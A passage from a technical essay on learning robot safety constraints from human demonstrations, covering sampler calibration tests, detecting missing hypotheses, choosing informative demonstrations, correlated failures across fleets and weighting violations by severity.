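If the sampler is exact and ties have probability zero, this count is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to L. The designer repeats the procedure many times and plots a histogram of the counts. A U shape means the sampler's distributions are too narrow, a hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope indicates bias. Dependent draws from a Markov chain also produce peaks at the ends, so the designer has to thin the chain first.

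The variational approximation with a standard deviation of 0.2 m instead of 0.3 m would fail this test. With L = 19, each of the 20 possible counts should occur 5% of the time, but the lowest and highest would each occur about 12% of the time. The test can also reveal a missed explanation that ordinary convergence diagnostics do not detect. If the chains return only clearance rules, they will be wrong in every simulated problem where the left side is off limits.

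A single simulated problem isn't enough to test the sampler, because an unlucky dataset can put the truth far from the centre of a correct posterior, and faulty code that makes the posterior too wide appears to succeed. Talts and colleagues recommend about 20 simulations per histogram bar, so a histogram with 20 bars takes 400 runs of the sampler. At an hour per run, that is more than two weeks on one machine.

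Even a perfect histogram is no evidence that the model is correct. The simulated experts follow the assumed likelihood by construction, so a sampler for the biased clearance model passes the test. The test also averages over simulated datasets, so a sampler that passes could still fail on the real one.

### Testing the model

To test the model, the designer needs data on real people's behaviour that the inference did not use. The designer could hold back some demonstrations and compare them with the posterior's predictions. If hypotheses with 30% of the posterior probability forbid a route that the expert takes without hesitation, something is probably wrong with the hypotheses or the likelihood. Detours that no sampled hypothesis can explain suggest a missing constraint.

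However, held-out demonstrations won't reveal the bias in the posterior if they come from the same people who misjudge distances, because they will show the same bias.

Corrections can reveal such a bias if the people giving them know the true requirement. Suppose observers watch the robot in 20 homes, each with its own posterior, and intervene when it is about to pass too close. If the risk is 5%, the probability of interventions in four or more homes is 1.6%. If the risk is 26%, that probability is 80%. Observing 20 real homes therefore reveals more about this error than drawing any number of posterior samples.

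A robot can also check whether any of its hypotheses explains what a person does. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) does this by inferring α along with the objective. If α is low under every hypothesis, the person's behavior looks random to the robot, which suggests that the right hypothesis is missing.

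They tested the idea on a seven-joint arm that moved a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's hypotheses covered efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. Twelve people gave demonstrations. When they avoided the laptop, the robot found the right objective with a high α. A simulated demonstration then kept the cup away from a person's body, which none of the hypotheses covered. The resulting posterior was spread almost evenly over all objectives, at the lowest values of α.

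For physical corrections, Bobu and colleagues compare the person's push with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features in the robot's model. When a person turned the cup upright, most of the effort appeared wasted, because none of the robot's hypotheses involved the cup's angle. A robot with a fixed α wrongly treated these pushes as information about the table and began to oscillate. The robot that estimated α mostly ignored them.

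In a scenario program, a low α would move the posterior back towards the prior, making the sampled constraints more varied and the policy more cautious. This is safer than false confidence, but the samples would still omit the missing constraint. Bobu and colleagues also warn that a rich set of hypotheses can explain almost any single input fairly well, so the robot may mistake a missing hypothesis for noise until it has seen many different inputs.

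### New demonstrations instead of more samples

Posterior samples contain no information about the true constraint beyond what is in D and the model. Drawing more of them approximates the posterior more accurately but doesn't make it narrower. Adding a new demonstration to D reduces the posterior variance on average, if the model is right.

How well the designer can tell possible constraints apart depends heavily on the choice of demonstration. In the corridor with cells A and B, any number of detours leaves both explanations equally probable. The designer could instead ask the expert to start between the two cells, and one such demonstration would be enough to distinguish them. If only A is forbidden, the expert will almost certainly drive forward through B, and if only B is forbidden, the expert has to go back through A.

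Qiu and colleagues measured the benefit of such choices by comparing the demonstrations their algorithm requests with randomly chosen ones. The table shows the share of test points each method wrongly marked as safe or unsafe.

| Simulated system and constraint | Chosen demonstrations | Random demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first constraint | 0.04% | 2.12% |
| Unicycle, second constraint | 0% | 0.88% |
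| Unicycle, third constraint | 0.44% | 5.08% |
| Quadcopter, hourglass-shaped obstacle | 0.81% | 5.77% |

In the unicycle tests, most of the improvement was near the obstacles' edges, where a planner's short routes are likely to pass. The simulated experts were optimal, as the method assumes, so the experiment measures the value of better questions when the model is right.

Results for rewards are similar. When Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the environment's dynamics for each demonstration, the learner needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses queries by how much information they are expected to provide and bounds the expected number of demonstrations needed, even if the expert is imperfect.

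The robot can also describe the information it needs. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, describes them in plain language and asks for demonstrations that address them. This recovered rewards better than random queries did. Asking seems especially useful because wide variation may mean either that the person doesn't care about the feature or that they found it hard to control.

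### Tasks that fail together

If 1,000 robots follow the same learned rule with a violation probability of 5%, the likely number of violations depends on whether the robots share one true constraint. If they do, there is a 95% chance that none of them breaks it and a 5% chance that all 1,000 do. If each robot's true constraint were instead an independent draw from the posterior, about 50 robots would break theirs, usually between 36 and 64. The expected number of violations is 50 in both cases, so an objective based on that expectation doesn't distinguish them.

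The same applies to one robot with many tasks. If the designer certifies 20 policies separately at 5%, the probability that at least one breaks the true constraint could be as low as 5%, if all 20 fail under the same hypotheses, or as high as 100%. The designer can avoid this uncertainty by testing the policies together, counting a posterior sample as a violation if any of the 20 breaks the sampled constraint. At β = 0.001, 135 samples without a violation then certify a 5% risk for the whole set.

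Feedback can limit the failures, even though they are still not independent. Chou and colleagues update the belief with constraint information that the robot gathers while it moves. If the robots in a fleet share this information and start at different times, the first violation could prevent the rest. This works only if a robot can detect that it has broken the constraint. A robot can easily detect contact with an obstacle, but it may have more trouble detecting that it has broken an unwritten rule about privacy.

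### Violations of different severity

A chance constraint counts a scratched table and an injured person as one violation each. Suppose a robot should avoid two regions, with a penalty of 10 for entering the milder one and 100 for entering the worse one. Policy A has a 4% chance of entering the worse region, and policy B has a 6% chance of entering the milder one. At ε = 5%, the chance constraint accepts A and rejects B, although the expected penalty is 4 for A and 0.6 for B.

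Limiting the conditional value-at-risk, as the vertical-farm planner did, would reverse this choice, because the average penalty in the worst 5% of cases is 80 for A and 10 for B. To set such a limit, the designer needs to know the penalties as well as the boundaries, and preference data can help. Papadimitriou and Brown note that their margins reflect how severe each constraint is, and suggest using those margins to decide what to ask the expert next.

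A designer who wants to keep chance constraints can give each kind of harm its own risk level. With ε = 5% for the milder region and 0.1% for the worse one, policy A fails. Testing a policy at 0.1% takes about 50 times as many samples as at 5%. The result at 0.1% also depends on hypotheses with very little posterior probability, for which the demonstrations often provide the least information and the prior matters most.
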